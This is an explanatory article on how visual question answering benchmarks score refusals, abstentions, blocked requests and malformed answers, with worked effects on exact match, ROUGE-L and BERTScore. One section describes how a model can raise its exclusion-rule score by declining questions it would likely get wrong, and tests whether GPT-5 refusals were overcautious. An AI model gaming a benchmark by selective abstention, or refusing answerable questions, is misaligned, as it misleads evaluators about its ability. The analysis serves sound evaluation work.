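# How to score refusals and malformed answers in visual question answering benchmarks, and what the choice does to exact match, ROUGE and BERTScore

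## How a visual question answering score is made, and where non-answers enter

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering questions about images. A VQA benchmark is a collection of images, questions and reference answers. Researchers run a model on every question, score each reply against the reference answers and publish the average. Most models they test today are vision-language models, which take images and text and write text. These models can write anything, and some of their replies contain no answer that the scoring code can use. Whoever runs the benchmark has to decide how to score those replies, and that choice changes the model's average score.

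Take a photograph of two men at a bus stop, the question "What colour is the jacket of the man on the left?", an instruction to answer in one word, and the reference answer "red". Five models might reply as follows:

- "Red"
- "The man on the left is wearing a red jacket with a hood."
- "I'm sorry, but I can't describe people in photographs."
- "The picture is too dark to tell."
- an empty string

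A teacher marking by hand would accept "Red" and the sentence about the hood, but would have to think about the other replies. Code that scores thousands of replies needs a rule for each case in advance, including the sentence about the hood, which does not match the reference exactly.

### The steps from question to score

*Tanawpamana* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark on Philippine heritage sites, has one of the simplest current scoring pipelines. The evaluators ask the model for one sentence of reasoning followed by an answer in a fixed format, store the complete reply, extract the answer label and compare it with the correct one. Non-answers can arise at each step.

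The prompt affects how many usable answers a model gives. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) gave three open models questions that could not be answered from the images, and varied only an added instruction about refusing. Telling the model to refuse when the image lacked evidence, or to refuse any request that "should not be answered", raised the share of refusals by 18 to 45 percentage points. Listing answer options in the prompt can also change how often a model abstains. *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) asked unanswerable questions about impossible or fictional scenes. The open model LLaVA 7B abstained on at most 4% of them when the prompt listed options and on more than 95% when it did not. Without options, it also abstained on about 97% of a sample of ordinary, answerable questions, so its abstentions depended far more on the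 prompt than on the images.

The parser then extracts the answer from the reply, usually alongside normalisation, which removes differences in spelling and layout that should not affect the score. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, documents its parser unusually fully. The code strips control characters and surplus spaces, then tries seven patterns in a fixed order: the full text of an option, a label at the start ("3. Tryptophan"), a bare label, a boxed label, a label in parentheses at the end, a phrase such as "the answer is 3", and a circled digit at the end. The first pattern that yields a valid label determines the answer. Part of the boxed-label pattern is there only to catch `oxed{3}`, which remains when some software misreads the start of the LaTeX command for a box as a backspace character and the clean-up step deletes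 it. On questions with two correct options, the parser does not split a sentence that names both.

The metric then turns the parsed answer, or the whole reply if the question is open-ended, into a number. Exact match gives 1 if the normalised reply equals a reference answer and 0 otherwise. ROUGE-L measures word overlap by the longest sequence of words that the reply and reference share in order, and BERTScore measures similarity by comparing a language model's vectors for their tokens. Strict matching penalises the sentence about the hooded jacket. *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) examined replies that at least four of five human raters accepted, even though the replies matched at most one of ten reference answers. One of four common causes of the mismatch was that the reply was verbose, too specific or too vague.

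The last step is to average the instance scores. In *VHELM* (2024), a suite that runs vision-language models on 21 existing datasets, a task's score is the mean over all its instances. This step matters when some instances have no answer.

### Kinds of non-answer

A non-answer is any reply from which the pipeline gets no usable answer, whatever the cause. The causes lie in different places:

| Kind | What happens | Where the cause lies |
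|---|---|---|
| Policy refusal | The model declines on grounds of safety, privacy or other policy | The model |
| Abstention | The model replies that it does not know, or that the image does not settle the question | The model |
| Provider block | A filter outside the model stops the request, and the pipeline receives an error, an empty reply or a refusal code | The service around the model |
| Malformed answer that states an answer | The reply names an answer in a form that the parser does not cover | The parser, and the model's handling of the format |
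| Malformed answer that commits to none | The reply describes the image, rambles or contradicts itself | The model |
| Truncation | The output reaches its length limit before the answer | The evaluator's settings, and the model's wordiness |
| Infrastructure error | A timeout, rate limit or server fault leaves no reply | The service, or the evaluator's own machines |

Real replies do not always fit neatly into these categories. Suresh and colleagues separate refusals for lack of visual evidence from safety refusals, and use another label for generic refusals that give neither reason. They also flag replies that mix refusal language with a real attempt to answer. A parser that searches for colour words would treat the hypothetical reply "I can't be certain, but the jacket looks red" as an answer, while a filter that searches for "I can't" would treat it as a refusal.

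Abstention is sometimes the right reply, as it is on the questions in *VisionTrap*. One of the bias tests in *VHELM* asks whether the person in a picture is a dentist or a dental hygienist, and the sample reply is "Unclear". Where a benchmark offers such a reply as an option or a reference, it counts as an answer, and the parser can read it like any other. Abstentions become a scoring problem when the reference is a specific answer such as "red".

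Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three forms of refusal for its Claude models: a safety classifier stops the output and the service attaches a refusal code, the service rejects the input with an error, or the model itself declines in ordinary text. When the classifier stops the output, the service still returns a successful response, which in Anthropic's example contains a fragment of text. An evaluation script that checks only for errors and reads only the text would pass that fragment to the parser and record the refusal as a malformed answer. Anthropic also recommends retrying refused requests on another Claude model. That makes sense in a product, but an evaluator who did the same would credit one model with another's answers.

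With other providers, evaluators can also distinguish the causes of non-answers if they store the codes. In Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*, a blocked prompt produces no candidate reply, while a reply stopped for safety gets a different code from one that hit the token limit. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* lists separate error codes for images that violate content policy, server faults and rate limits. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide to forcing replies into a fixed format, a safety refusal or the token limit can still break the format, but software can detect the refusals.

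An empty reply without such a code can have several causes. A filter may have removed the text, or the connection may have failed. The reply may also have been truncated. OpenAI counts a model's hidden reasoning towards the output limit, so the model can reach that limit before it has written anything visible, as a reply in the forum thread *GPT 5 returning empty reasoning and no content output with stored prompt* points out. Or the model may have left the answer out on purpose. When Xun and colleagues removed the images from their exam questions, GPT-5 family models sometimes returned a correctly formatted reply with an empty answer field and an explanation that the figure was missing. *MathDoc* (2026), which tests the transcription of noisy exam papers, treats an empty output as an implicit refusal, and as the right response where the reference marks the passage as unrecognisable.

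Malformed answers vary just as much. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) ran the released scoring code of eight multimodal benchmarks on five open models small enough for a single 16 GB graphics card. On MMAD, a benchmark of industrial defect inspection, the parser failed on 29% of replies from Pixtral-12B and 37% of those from Llama-3.2-11B. Human readers who did not know the correct answers read 110 of these failures and found that the model had chosen an option in only 23% of them, so most of the failures came from the models rather than the parser. Truncation explained little, since quadrupling the length limit lowered the failure rates only to 27% and 33%. On ScienceQA, a benchmark of school science questions, most of Llama's failures came from the parser. It accepts only the literal wording "The answer is B.", and 460 of Llama's 507 failures contained "The answer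 is (B)" or the same phrase with another letter.

### The possible rules

Benchmarks deal with non-answers in six main ways, some of which an evaluator can combine:

- The failure rule keeps every non-answer in the average with a score of zero. Xun and colleagues apply it to refusals, parse failures, inference errors and missing items alike, so that every model has the same denominator.
- The exclusion rule removes non-answers and averages over the rest. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, does this for provider errors: each model gets three attempts at a question, and the average covers only the usable ones.
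- As-is scoring passes the text of the non-answer to the metric like any other reply.
- A parser fallback is whatever the scoring code does when the parser finds nothing, such as guess, pick the closest option or mark the reply wrong.
- Recovery puts a judge, a language model that extracts or grades answers, in front of the metric to find an answer that the parser missed.
- Scoring refusal as a third outcome gives it a category or a value of its own, apart from right and wrong.

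Of these, the parser fallback is the easiest to overlook, because it takes up a few lines of code that papers seldom describe. In an example from Hasan and Lwowski, a model was asked whether an industrial part was defective, yes or no, and replied "The object is a nail." MMAD's fallback picks the option with the closest spelling, however distant, so it chose "Yes" and the reply was scored as correct. A fallback that marks unparsed replies wrong would have given zero. Another kind ignores the text and takes the option the model assigns the highest probability. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes such a fallback for a text-only test. It is part of scoring software built in-house because stricter open-source parsers may miss correct answers over formatting.

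When the parser fails to find an answer in a reply, each of the eight benchmarks that Hasan and Lwowski audited uses one of four fallbacks. MMAD, OmniMedVQA and PMC-VQA pick the closest option, and MathVista does too, but only after a language model has tried to extract the answer. MMMU and ScienceQA draw an option at random, POPE counts the reply as "yes", and MathVision marks it wrong. Hasan and Lwowski define the non-compliance rate as the share of replies on which the parser fails.

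### Notation

Let N be the number of questions, A the number to which the model gives a usable answer, and C the number it answers correctly. Coverage is A/N. The failure rule gives a score of C/N and the exclusion rule gives C/A, and a simple identity connects them:

C/N = (A/N) × (C/A)

The failure-rule score is therefore the exclusion-rule score multiplied by coverage, and the two are equal only when A = N or C = 0. Suppose a model faces 1,000 four-option questions, gives 900 usable answers and gets 720 right. Its coverage is 90%, and it scores 72% under the failure rule and 80% under the exclusion rule. A fallback that guesses at random would add 25 correct answers on average, for a score of 74.5%. If a judge instead found a stated answer in 40 of the 100 non-answers, 30 of them correct, A would rise to 940 and C to 750, and the model would score 75% under the failure rule and 79.8% under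 the exclusion rule.

Both the model and the parser affect A. In the ScienceQA case, a parser that also accepted the parentheses would raise Llama's coverage from about 16% to about 92% on the same replies. The non-compliance rate can also differ from 1 − A/N, because a request that fails with an error may never reach the parser.

For metrics that give partial credit, S, the sum of the scores on the A usable answers, replaces C, so the two rules become S/N and S/A. As-is scoring also adds T, the metric's total score for the text of the non-answers, which gives (S + T)/N. This equals the score under the failure rule only when T is zero.

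### One rule for several metrics

That last term matters because benchmarks often report several metrics together. *RRS-10K* (2026), a test of 52 models on rare remote sensing images, uses accuracy for multiple-choice questions, and BLEU (another word-overlap measure), ROUGE-L and BERTScore for captions and other generated text. *VHELM* lists exact match, a looser version of exact match, ROUGE-L, BLEU, two other overlap measures and a judge's ratings for its visual perception tasks. The catalogue in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) includes exact match, edit similarity and grading by GPT models. Some newer benchmarks have dropped the overlap metrics. *SenseBench* (2026), also on remote sensing, keeps exact match for multiple choice but has a judge grade the descriptions, on the ground that BLEU and ROUGE miss fine differences of meaning.

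When an evaluation uses several metrics, the evaluator needs a rule for non-answers that works for all of them. Under exact match, a refusal to describe people in a photograph scores zero whether the code counts it as a failure or scores its text as is, so the choice can go unnoticed. Under ROUGE-L or BERTScore, the same refusal can earn partial credit if its text is scored. Two laboratories with identical replies can therefore report the same exact match score but different ROUGE-L or BERTScore results if they handle refusals differently.

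## What exact match, ROUGE and BERTScore give to a non-answer

None of the three metrics detects refusals, so when a non-answer is scored as is, its score depends on the metric, the length of the reference and small details of the code, such as whether it splits "can't" into two words.

### Exact match and VQA accuracy

Exact match gives 1 only to a reply that equals a reference after normalisation. In VQA, normalisation usually removes punctuation and articles and turns number words into digits, as Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues explain in *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023). Most code also ignores capitals. After these steps, "Two red umbrellas." and "2 red umbrellas" count as the same answer.

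Of the five replies about the man at the bus stop, only "Red" scores 1. The correct sentence about the red jacket with a hood scores 0, the same as the refusal.

Normalisation can cause exact match to give a non-answer a score of 1. Suppose the question is "Which letter is on the door?" and the reference is "A". Code that removes articles turns this reference into an empty string. Unless the code guards against that, an empty reply then matches the reference exactly, and so does a reply that hit its length limit after the word "The".

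Many VQA datasets collect ten answers per question from different people and give partial credit for agreeing with a few of them. The usual formula is

VQA accuracy = min(matches/3, 1)

where "matches" is the number of the ten references that equal the reply after normalisation. If six people wrote "red", two "dark red", one "maroon" and one "burgundy", then "red" scores 1, "dark red" 0.67 and "maroon" 0.33. A refusal in a full sentence matches nobody and scores 0. A one-word abstention can do better: if three of the ten people wrote "unclear", a model that replies "Unclear" gets full marks.

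Ten references allow for synonyms, but they do not raise the score of the sentence about the hooded jacket, because no annotator is likely to have written exactly that. They also do not guarantee that a full score is possible. Mensink and colleagues found that on A-OKVQA, a benchmark whose questions need knowledge from outside the image, 86% of questions have at least three equivalent answers among their ten. On the other 14%, no reply can score 1.

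With a single reference, exact match is stricter still. Mensink and colleagues tested this on their own benchmark of detailed questions about plants, animals and landmarks. Six experts, with the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them, produced three answers to each of 100 questions, and a human judge decided whether each answer matched the reference. Exact match agreed with the judge in 68% of cases. In every disagreement, exact match rejected an answer that the judge accepted, even though the code allowed some leeway, such as accepting a year that was off by one. The figure dates from 2023 and is for human-written answers, so the rate could be quite different for a current model told to answer in one word.

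Benchmarks without images have the same problem. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) collected human ratings of model answers to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, using only answers that did not exactly match a reference. In 55% of the answer-reference pairs, the raters found the model's answer at least as good as the reference.

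### ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L comes from the evaluation of summaries. The shared sequence of words that it measures, called the longest common subsequence (LCS), may have other words in between. With m words in the reference and n in the reply, recall is LCS/m and precision is LCS/n. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

F = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

Against a one-word reference, a refusal usually gets a ROUGE score of 0 because it is unlikely to contain that word. "I'm sorry, but I can't describe people in photographs" does not contain "red", for example. But if the question were "Who is waiting at the bus stop?" and the reference "people", the same refusal would match by chance and score 2 × 1 / (1 + 11) = 0.17. That is higher than the score of the correct sentence about the red hooded jacket against "red", which is 2 × 1 / (1 + 13) = 0.14.

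Refusals earn much more when the reference is a full sentence. Take the reference "The person in the image is holding a red umbrella", which has ten words, and five possible replies:

| Reply | Kind | n | LCS | Recall | Precision | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a red umbrella" | Correct | 3 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't identify the person in this image" | Policy refusal | 13 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
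| "I can't identify the person in the image" | Policy refusal | 9 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| "The person in the image is holding something, but I can't say what it is" | Abstention | 16 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| "The person in the image is holding a blue kite" | Wrong | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The longer refusal scores 8/23 = 0.35 because it shares the words "the", "person", "in" and "image" with the reference, though none of them helps answer the question. The correct reply omits those words and scores 6/13 = 0.46. Dropping the apology and changing "this" to "the" raises the refusal's score to 10/19 = 0.53, above that of the correct reply. The wrong answer scores highest because it copies all of the reference except the two words that answer the question.

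These word counts are for code that splits "I'm" and "can't" at the apostrophe. If the code keeps them whole, the longer refusal has 11 words and scores 8/21 = 0.38.

Reporting recall or precision instead of F changes the ranking. All three non-answers score higher than the correct reply on recall, but the correct reply scores highest on precision, followed by the wrong answer.

The score also depends on the form of the non-answer. If a provider's filter blocks the umbrella question and the pipeline stores an empty string, the LCS and the score are both 0. A model that declines the same question in words gets 0.35 or 0.53, although the user learns equally little from it.

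Some evaluators use a ROUGE-L cut-off to decide whether a reply is correct. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) lists several studies that count a reply as correct if its ROUGE-L F reaches 0.5. That rule would reject the correct reply in the table and accept the shorter refusal, the abstention and the wrong answer. Changing the cut-off would not fix this, because the correct reply has the second-lowest score of the five.

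Santilli and colleagues also compared seven common ways of deciding correctness with human ratings of 450 model replies to text questions. For ROUGE-L F, agreement with the raters depended heavily on the cut-off, and the best cut-off varied with the task and with how wordy the replies were. Requiring a ROUGE-L recall of 1, so that every word of the reference appears in order, agreed with the raters better than any other method except those that use a model as judge. With one-word references, this rule correctly passes the bus-stop reply about the hooded jacket and fails the refusal. But it would also pass "It could be red or brown, the picture is too dark to tell". Santilli and colleagues note a similar weakness, that a model can score well on recall by giving several wrong answers alongside the right one.

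### BERTScore

Word overlap misses paraphrases, which is the problem that Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, set out to solve. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", older metrics such as BLEU prefer "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore works with similarity of meaning instead of identical words, in four steps:

1. An encoder, a language model that turns text into vectors, produces one vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word) in the reference and in the reply. The vector for a word depends on the words around it.
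2. The code computes the cosine similarity of every reference token with every reply token. It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. Greedy matching pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if another token already has the same partner.
4. The code averages the similarities of these pairs.

With x for the reference, y for the reply and |x| and |y| for their numbers of tokens, the formulas are:

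R = (1/|x|) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) × Σⱼ maxᵢ sim(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall R averages over the reference tokens, and precision P over the reply tokens. Papers that report "BERTScore" without further detail usually mean F.

A small example with invented similarities shows what happens to a refusal. The reference is "red umbrella" and the reply is "I cannot say":

| | I | cannot | say |
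|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| umbrella | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The best match for "red" is "cannot" (0.82), and the best match for "umbrella" is "say" (0.83), so recall is R = (0.82 + 0.83)/2 = 0.825. Precision averages the best matches for the reply's three tokens, so P = (0.80 + 0.82 + 0.83)/3 = 0.817, and F is 0.82. Greedy matching gives every token a match, so even unrelated words contribute to the score.

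The invented values are high because real BERTScores are usually high. BERTScore can range from −1 to 1, but with the default English encoder, RoBERTa-large (2019), almost any two pieces of text score as similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the geometry of the learned vectors may be the cause, because the cosine between any two vectors is high if they all point in roughly the same direction. BERTScore also matches each token with the most similar token in the other text, which raises the average further. According to a note in the BERTScore code repository, scores with this encoder fall mostly between 0.85 and 0.95.

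Two random English sentences get a BERTScore of about 0.83, according to a maintainer of the code. The maintainer was replying to a question on the project's GitHub page, *Different hug_trans version cause different BertScore* (dzf0023, 2023). The user had found that the string "aaaaaa" scored 0.81 against the reference "hello there". The maintainer got the same result and called it reasonable for this encoder.

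By the same logic, a refusal that has nothing in common with the reference should score about 0.83, and one that repeats the reference's wording should score higher. This is an inference from random sentences, and finding the score for a particular refusal requires running the code.

The code can also weight rare words more heavily, using weights computed from the references, but this option is off by default. With it on, if every reference in a benchmark begins with "The person in the image", those words get almost no weight, and repeating them adds little to a refusal's score. When a question has several references, the code keeps the best score, so a refusal only has to resemble one of them.

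According to the BERTScore page on PyPI, the Python package index, encoders such as RoBERTa cut off any text after 510 tokens. If the answer in a rambling reply comes after that point, BERTScore never compares it with the reference.

### Rescaling

Because raw scores bunch together near the top of the range, the library offers a rescaled version:

rescaled score = (x − b) / (1 − b)

Here x is the raw score and b is the average raw score of a large set of random sentence pairs. Each combination of language and encoder has its own b values for precision, recall and F. For English with the default encoder, b is about 0.83. After rescaling, a random pair scores about 0 and a perfect match still scores 1. In the maintainer's run, the F score for "aaaaaa" falls from 0.81 to −0.13. In the small example above, the refusal's score falls from 0.82 to −0.05.

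BERTScore's rescaling is linear, so it does not change which of two replies scores higher. Zhang and colleagues intended it only to make the scores easier to read. But it changes what a zero means, and evaluators most often give non-answers a zero.

### Empty replies

The library treats an empty reply as a special case. IQraQasim10 (2023), in *Warning*, quotes the message that users see, according to which the library is "setting raw BERTscores to 0". The important word is "raw", because rescaling comes afterwards. The Python library string2string contains an adapted copy of the code in which the order is easy to follow. The program computes the raw scores, keeps the best one where there are several references, and then applies the rescaling formula to all of them. It makes no exception for a raw 0. With b = 0.83, an empty reply therefore ends up at

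(0 − 0.83) / (1 − 0.83) = −4.9

Here is how that compares with other replies:

| Reply | Raw BERTScore | Rescaled BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| A close paraphrase of the reference (assumed score) | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| A text as similar as a random sentence | 0.83 | 0 |
| "aaaaaa" against "hello there" | 0.81 | −0.13 |
| An empty string | 0 | −4.9 |

So an empty string scores far lower than nonsense. On rescaled BERTScore, one empty reply cancels out the scores of about seven close paraphrases. If a provider blocks a response and returns an empty string, the response gets this penalty, while a refusal in words probably scores near 0.

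The same problem arises when an evaluator applies the failure rule by hand. A 0 entered for a non-answer before rescaling becomes −4.9, which is 5.6 points below the score of a close paraphrase. If the 0 is entered after rescaling, the non-answer gets the score of a random sentence and the drop is only 0.71 points, so the first penalty is nearly eight times as large. An evaluator who reports raw scores and enters 0 for each failure also applies the larger penalty, perhaps without noticing.

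A rescaled 0 is closer to a zero under exact match, which means no credit. The −4.9 is an artifact of the code that depends on where the encoder's scores happen to cluster, and no ordinary text would score that low. An evaluator who wants to treat all non-answers alike should therefore set them to 0 after rescaling, whether they are text or empty strings.

Version 0.3.10 of the BERTScore library fixed an error that gave empty replies a recall above zero, according to PyPI. Other software that runs BERTScore may add its own rule. For instance, according to its documentation, Repro's implementation of *Zhang et al. (2020)* gives empty inputs a precision, recall and F of 0, unlike the original code.

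The warning also doesn't always mean that a model produced no output. In the thread that IQraQasim10 started, a developer took it as a sign that a poorly trained model had produced empty reports. Another user got the same warning after comparing two full sentences. That user had probably passed each sentence to the library as a bare string instead of a list, so the library treated every character as a separate text and every space as an empty one.

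### A cut-off of 0.8

An evaluator may count a reply as correct when its BERTScore exceeds 0.8. With the default English encoder and raw scores, this rule would accept almost everything, including most refusals. The threshold is below the average score for random sentence pairs, and even "aaaaaa" passes when the reference answer is "hello there".

A threshold of 0.8 is much stricter after rescaling, because it corresponds to a raw score of 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.97. A correct reply in different words may well score below that. The example files on the library's page score 0.959 raw and 0.759 rescaled, so they pass the threshold before rescaling and fail it afterward.

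A cut-off chosen for one encoder cannot simply carry over to another. The library supports about 130 encoders, and its developers recommend one other than the default because its scores agree better with human ratings. Software versions can also matter. The user who asked about "aaaaaa" got 0.81 in one installation and 0.24 in another, and the maintainer could not reproduce the lower score.

According to the BERTScore library's PyPI page, authors should publish the code that the library prints with each result. This code identifies the encoder, the layer the vectors come from, the weighting, the software versions and whether the scores are rescaled. Readers need to know at least the encoder and whether the scores are rescaled to tell if a threshold such as "BERTScore above 0.8" is strict or lets nearly every answer through.

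Tuning the cut-off improves BERTScore's accuracy only slightly. Bulian and colleagues used BERTScore with a smaller encoder, BERT-Base, to decide whether SQuAD answers were equivalent to the reference, and compared its decisions with human ratings. It was right in 70% of cases with a cut-off of 0.5 and in 71% with the cut-off that worked best on the training data. Labelling every answer as not equivalent would have been right in 55% of cases, and simple word overlap with a tuned cut-off was right in 83%.

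### Similar wording, opposite meaning

Moving the cut-off would not fix this weakness, because a reply can closely resemble the reference and still contradict it. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) provides a test from medicine, in which language models were asked to write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of earlier ones. In one condition, the models received the abstracts of the original studies. In another, they received abstracts whose findings a language model had reversed, and they wrote conclusions that were coherent but false.

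A panel of three judge models compared the conclusions with the published ones on a scale from 0 to 5. For Gemini Flash 2.5, the average score fell from 3.16 with the true abstracts to 1.01 with the reversed ones. Its BERTScore fell from 0.855 to 0.845, a change smaller than the standard error. For five of the seven models, BERTScore was slightly higher with the reversed abstracts. The judges are imperfect, but their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.65 to 0.81 on a sample with either the true abstracts or no abstracts.

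Ha and colleagues do not name the encoder they used for BERTScore, so these scores are hard to interpret. If they used the default encoder, even the good conclusions scored barely higher than random sentences would, because 0.84 rescales to about 0.06.

The experiment used long medical texts and no refusals, so it can't be used to predict the score of a refusal to answer a question about a photograph. But because reversing the findings left the score where it was, it is implausible that a refusal scores a few tenths because it shows partial knowledge. The kite in the umbrella example shows the same thing for ROUGE-L.

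This is consistent with the original evidence for BERTScore. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the output of 363 translation and captioning systems, where it agreed with human ratings better than older metrics did. Those outputs were all attempts at a translation or a caption. A metric can rank such attempts well and still give a misleading score to a reply that doesn't attempt an answer.

### BERT matching

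BERT matching (BEM) is a classifier that Bulian and colleagues trained on about 9,000 human judgements of whether one answer can replace another. Given the question, the reference and the reply, it estimates the probability that the reply is equivalent to the reference. Evaluators usually count a reply as correct when that probability exceeds 0.5. Despite the similar name, BERTScore works differently, by comparing vectors from an encoder not trained to judge answers.

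Including the question matters when the same answer could be right for one question and wrong for another. In SQuAD, the reference for "What types of teachers are retiring the most?" is "secondary school teachers", and the model's answer is "secondary school". That answer is fine here, but it would be wrong if the question were about schools. BEM also treats the reference and the answer differently, because the raters accepted answers that added relevant information to the reference and rejected answers that left out something important. The F version of BERTScore gives the same result if the two texts are swapped.

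On the SQuAD test answers, BEM agreed with the human raters in 90% of cases and BERTScore in 70%. Mensink and colleagues then used BEM for questions about images. In the study where exact match agreed with the human judge in 68% of cases, BEM agreed in 96%. BEM was stricter than the judge in 3% of cases and more lenient in 1%.

A refusal should get 0 from BEM, since it contains none of the information in the reference. The sentence about the red jacket with a hood should get 1, provided the classifier does not treat the hood as misleading or superfluous. Both scores would be right. However, BEM learned only from short answers that reading models had copied from Wikipedia passages, so its training examples contained no refusals or apologies. Bulian and colleagues also found in a small experiment that it generally accepts answers that are more specific than the reference, even though the extra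 detail may be invented. Anyone using BEM on a benchmark with many refusals should first check a sample of them by hand.

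## The case for counting every non-answer as wrong

The argument for the failure rule, which keeps non-answers in the average with a score of zero, has four premises:

1. A benchmark measures how many correct answers a model delivers. Someone who asks about a photograph and gets a refusal or an error message has no answer, whatever the cause.
2. Two models' scores are comparable only if both averages cover the same questions.
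3. If non-answers drop out of the average, a model can raise its score by declining the questions it would probably get wrong.
4. Replying in the requested format is part of the task, because the software that uses the reply has to be able to read it.

The rule is also easy to apply. With exact match, the evaluator does not have to find out why a reply contains no answer, because every non-answer scores zero.

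### The same questions for every model

Xun and colleagues apply the rule strictly in JMed48k, their medical exam benchmark. They score refusals and parse failures as incorrect, along with inference errors (such as timeouts, HTTP errors or broken JSON wrappers) and missing items, which have no result in the run or its backups. They argue that this keeps the denominator fixed and prevents a model from improving its apparent accuracy by abstaining on difficult questions. They add that a licensing exam tests whether answers are correct, not whether the candidate knows when to abstain.

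Xun and colleagues also compare the models with the official pass marks. The median pass mark is about 74% for physicians and between 60% and 65% for the other ten professions. Suppose a model answers 70% of an exam and gets 80% of those answers right. If the pass mark is 60%, the model fails with a score of 56% under the failure rule but passes with 80% under the exclusion rule. Only the 56% is comparable with the pass mark, because the pass mark was set for people who sit the whole exam.

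A benchmark can drop questions and still have a fixed denominator if it drops the same ones for every model. Xun and colleagues dropped 93 questions that the Japanese health ministry had withdrawn or for which it had published no single usable answer. This left the same 12,484 questions for every model, 2,579 of them with images. Under the exclusion rule, however, each model's own replies determine which questions count.

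The rule is harder to defend for inference errors. A timeout may mean only that the server was busy, and the evaluator can usually send the question again. Xun and colleagues set retry policies for each model and counted any requests that still failed as wrong. A user would also have been left without an answer, but the same model could score higher on a day when the server was less busy. This matters little if such errors are rare, which readers can check only if the evaluator publishes how many there were.

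### Declining hard questions

Under the exclusion rule, a model can raise its score by declining questions on which it does worse than its average. Suppose a model is right on 60% of the questions it answers, and starts declining a group on which it would have been right 25% of the time. Its exclusion-rule score, C/A, rises because those questions no longer count. Its failure-rule score, C/N, falls because the model loses some correct answers while N stays the same. Declining a question can never raise the score under the failure rule.

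In JMed48k, Xun and colleagues ran the 2,579 image questions twice, with and without the images, to find out how much the models rely on them. Without the images, OpenAI's GPT-5 refused to answer 11.2% of the questions, and the smaller GPT-5 mini refused 20.3%.

Such refusals may mean that the models were overcautious and could have answered the questions, or that they were unable to answer them. To test this, Xun and colleagues resent 746 refused questions and instructed the models to give their best guess even if they could not see the figure. They got readable answers to 725. GPT-5 was right in 25.0% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 24.5%, against about 20% for random guessing. Xun and colleagues conclude that the refusals reflected real uncertainty. The text probably helped a little, since both models did slightly better than chance, but there is no sign that they refused questions they could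 have answered reliably.

Without images, GPT-5 mini's accuracy is 49.2% if refusals count as wrong and about 62% if they are excluded. If it had guessed every time, at the accuracy it showed in the control, it would have scored about 54%. Exclusion therefore gives it nearly eight points more than answering every question would have, because it declined the questions it was worst at. This does not imply that the model declined them to raise its score.

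The same refusals also reveal a limit of the failure rule. Xun and colleagues wanted to know how many percentage points the images add to each model's accuracy, and for the two GPT-5 models the result depends heavily on the treatment of refusals:

| Treatment of refusals | Image effect, GPT-5 | Image effect, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | +22.9 points | +23.1 points |
| Replace with the accuracy of the forced guesses | +20.1 points | +18.1 points |
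| Leave out | +17.0 points | +12.2 points |

When refusals count as wrong, GPT-5 mini appears to gain more from images than any of the other 19 models. Excluding refusals cuts its gain by about half, to well below GPT-5's. Much of the apparent gain comes from the model refusing to answer when the image is missing. Xun and colleagues acknowledge that the other two treatments better represent how these models use images, but they keep the failure rule in their main results because it is the most conservative and treats all models alike.

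Counting every non-answer as wrong suits the question of how many correct answers a model delivers, but it can distort comparisons between two conditions when the model refuses more often in one of them. It also rewards guessing. On a set of questions whose answer options were images, GPT-5 mini noticed that the options were missing once the images were removed and scored 8.1%, while random guessing would have scored about 20%. That gap is a reason to consider giving credit for justified abstention.

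### An exception for safety refusals

Some evaluators count malformed answers as wrong but make an exception for refusals on safety grounds. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) used 61 prompts to test how wording affects ten vision-language models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, and so had to process many oddly formatted replies.

They extract answers in two stages. A search pattern first looks for an option letter. If it finds none, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, tries to infer the intended letter from the reply. If that also fails, the reply counts as incorrect. In a manual check on one of the benchmarks, the extracted letter matched a human reading in 99.7% of replies from the open model InternVL2.5-38B and 99.3% of those from GPT-4o. Extraction errors can therefore explain few of the zeros.

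Ismithdeen and colleagues make an exception for GPT-4o, which sometimes replied with a disclaimer instead of an answer. They exclude these replies from the accuracy calculation, unlike other invalid replies, because they want to measure whether the model understands the question, without interference from "external content moderation policies". They do not distinguish refusals that GPT-4o wrote itself from requests that a filter outside the model blocked, although the disclaimers suggest that at least some were policy refusals in the model's own text.

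This exception conflicts with the premise about denominators because it applies only to GPT-4o, whose accuracy can then cover fewer questions than the other models' accuracy. Also, if the benchmark measures the answers a model delivers, the reason for a refusal is irrelevant. Someone who wants to measure visual understanding could reply that a policy refusal provides no information about it, so a zero would be misleading. This is a disagreement about what the score should measure, and data on refusals can't settle it.

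However, another finding from Ismithdeen and colleagues weakens the case for the exception. Some of their prompts used "$LETTER" as a placeholder for the option letter, as in "Best Choice: $LETTER". GPT-4o refused more often when the prompt contained the dollar sign, so they removed the sign from all of its prompts. A refusal that depends on a punctuation mark looks more like a failure to handle the prompt, which the failure rule would count, than the result of a policy about the image.

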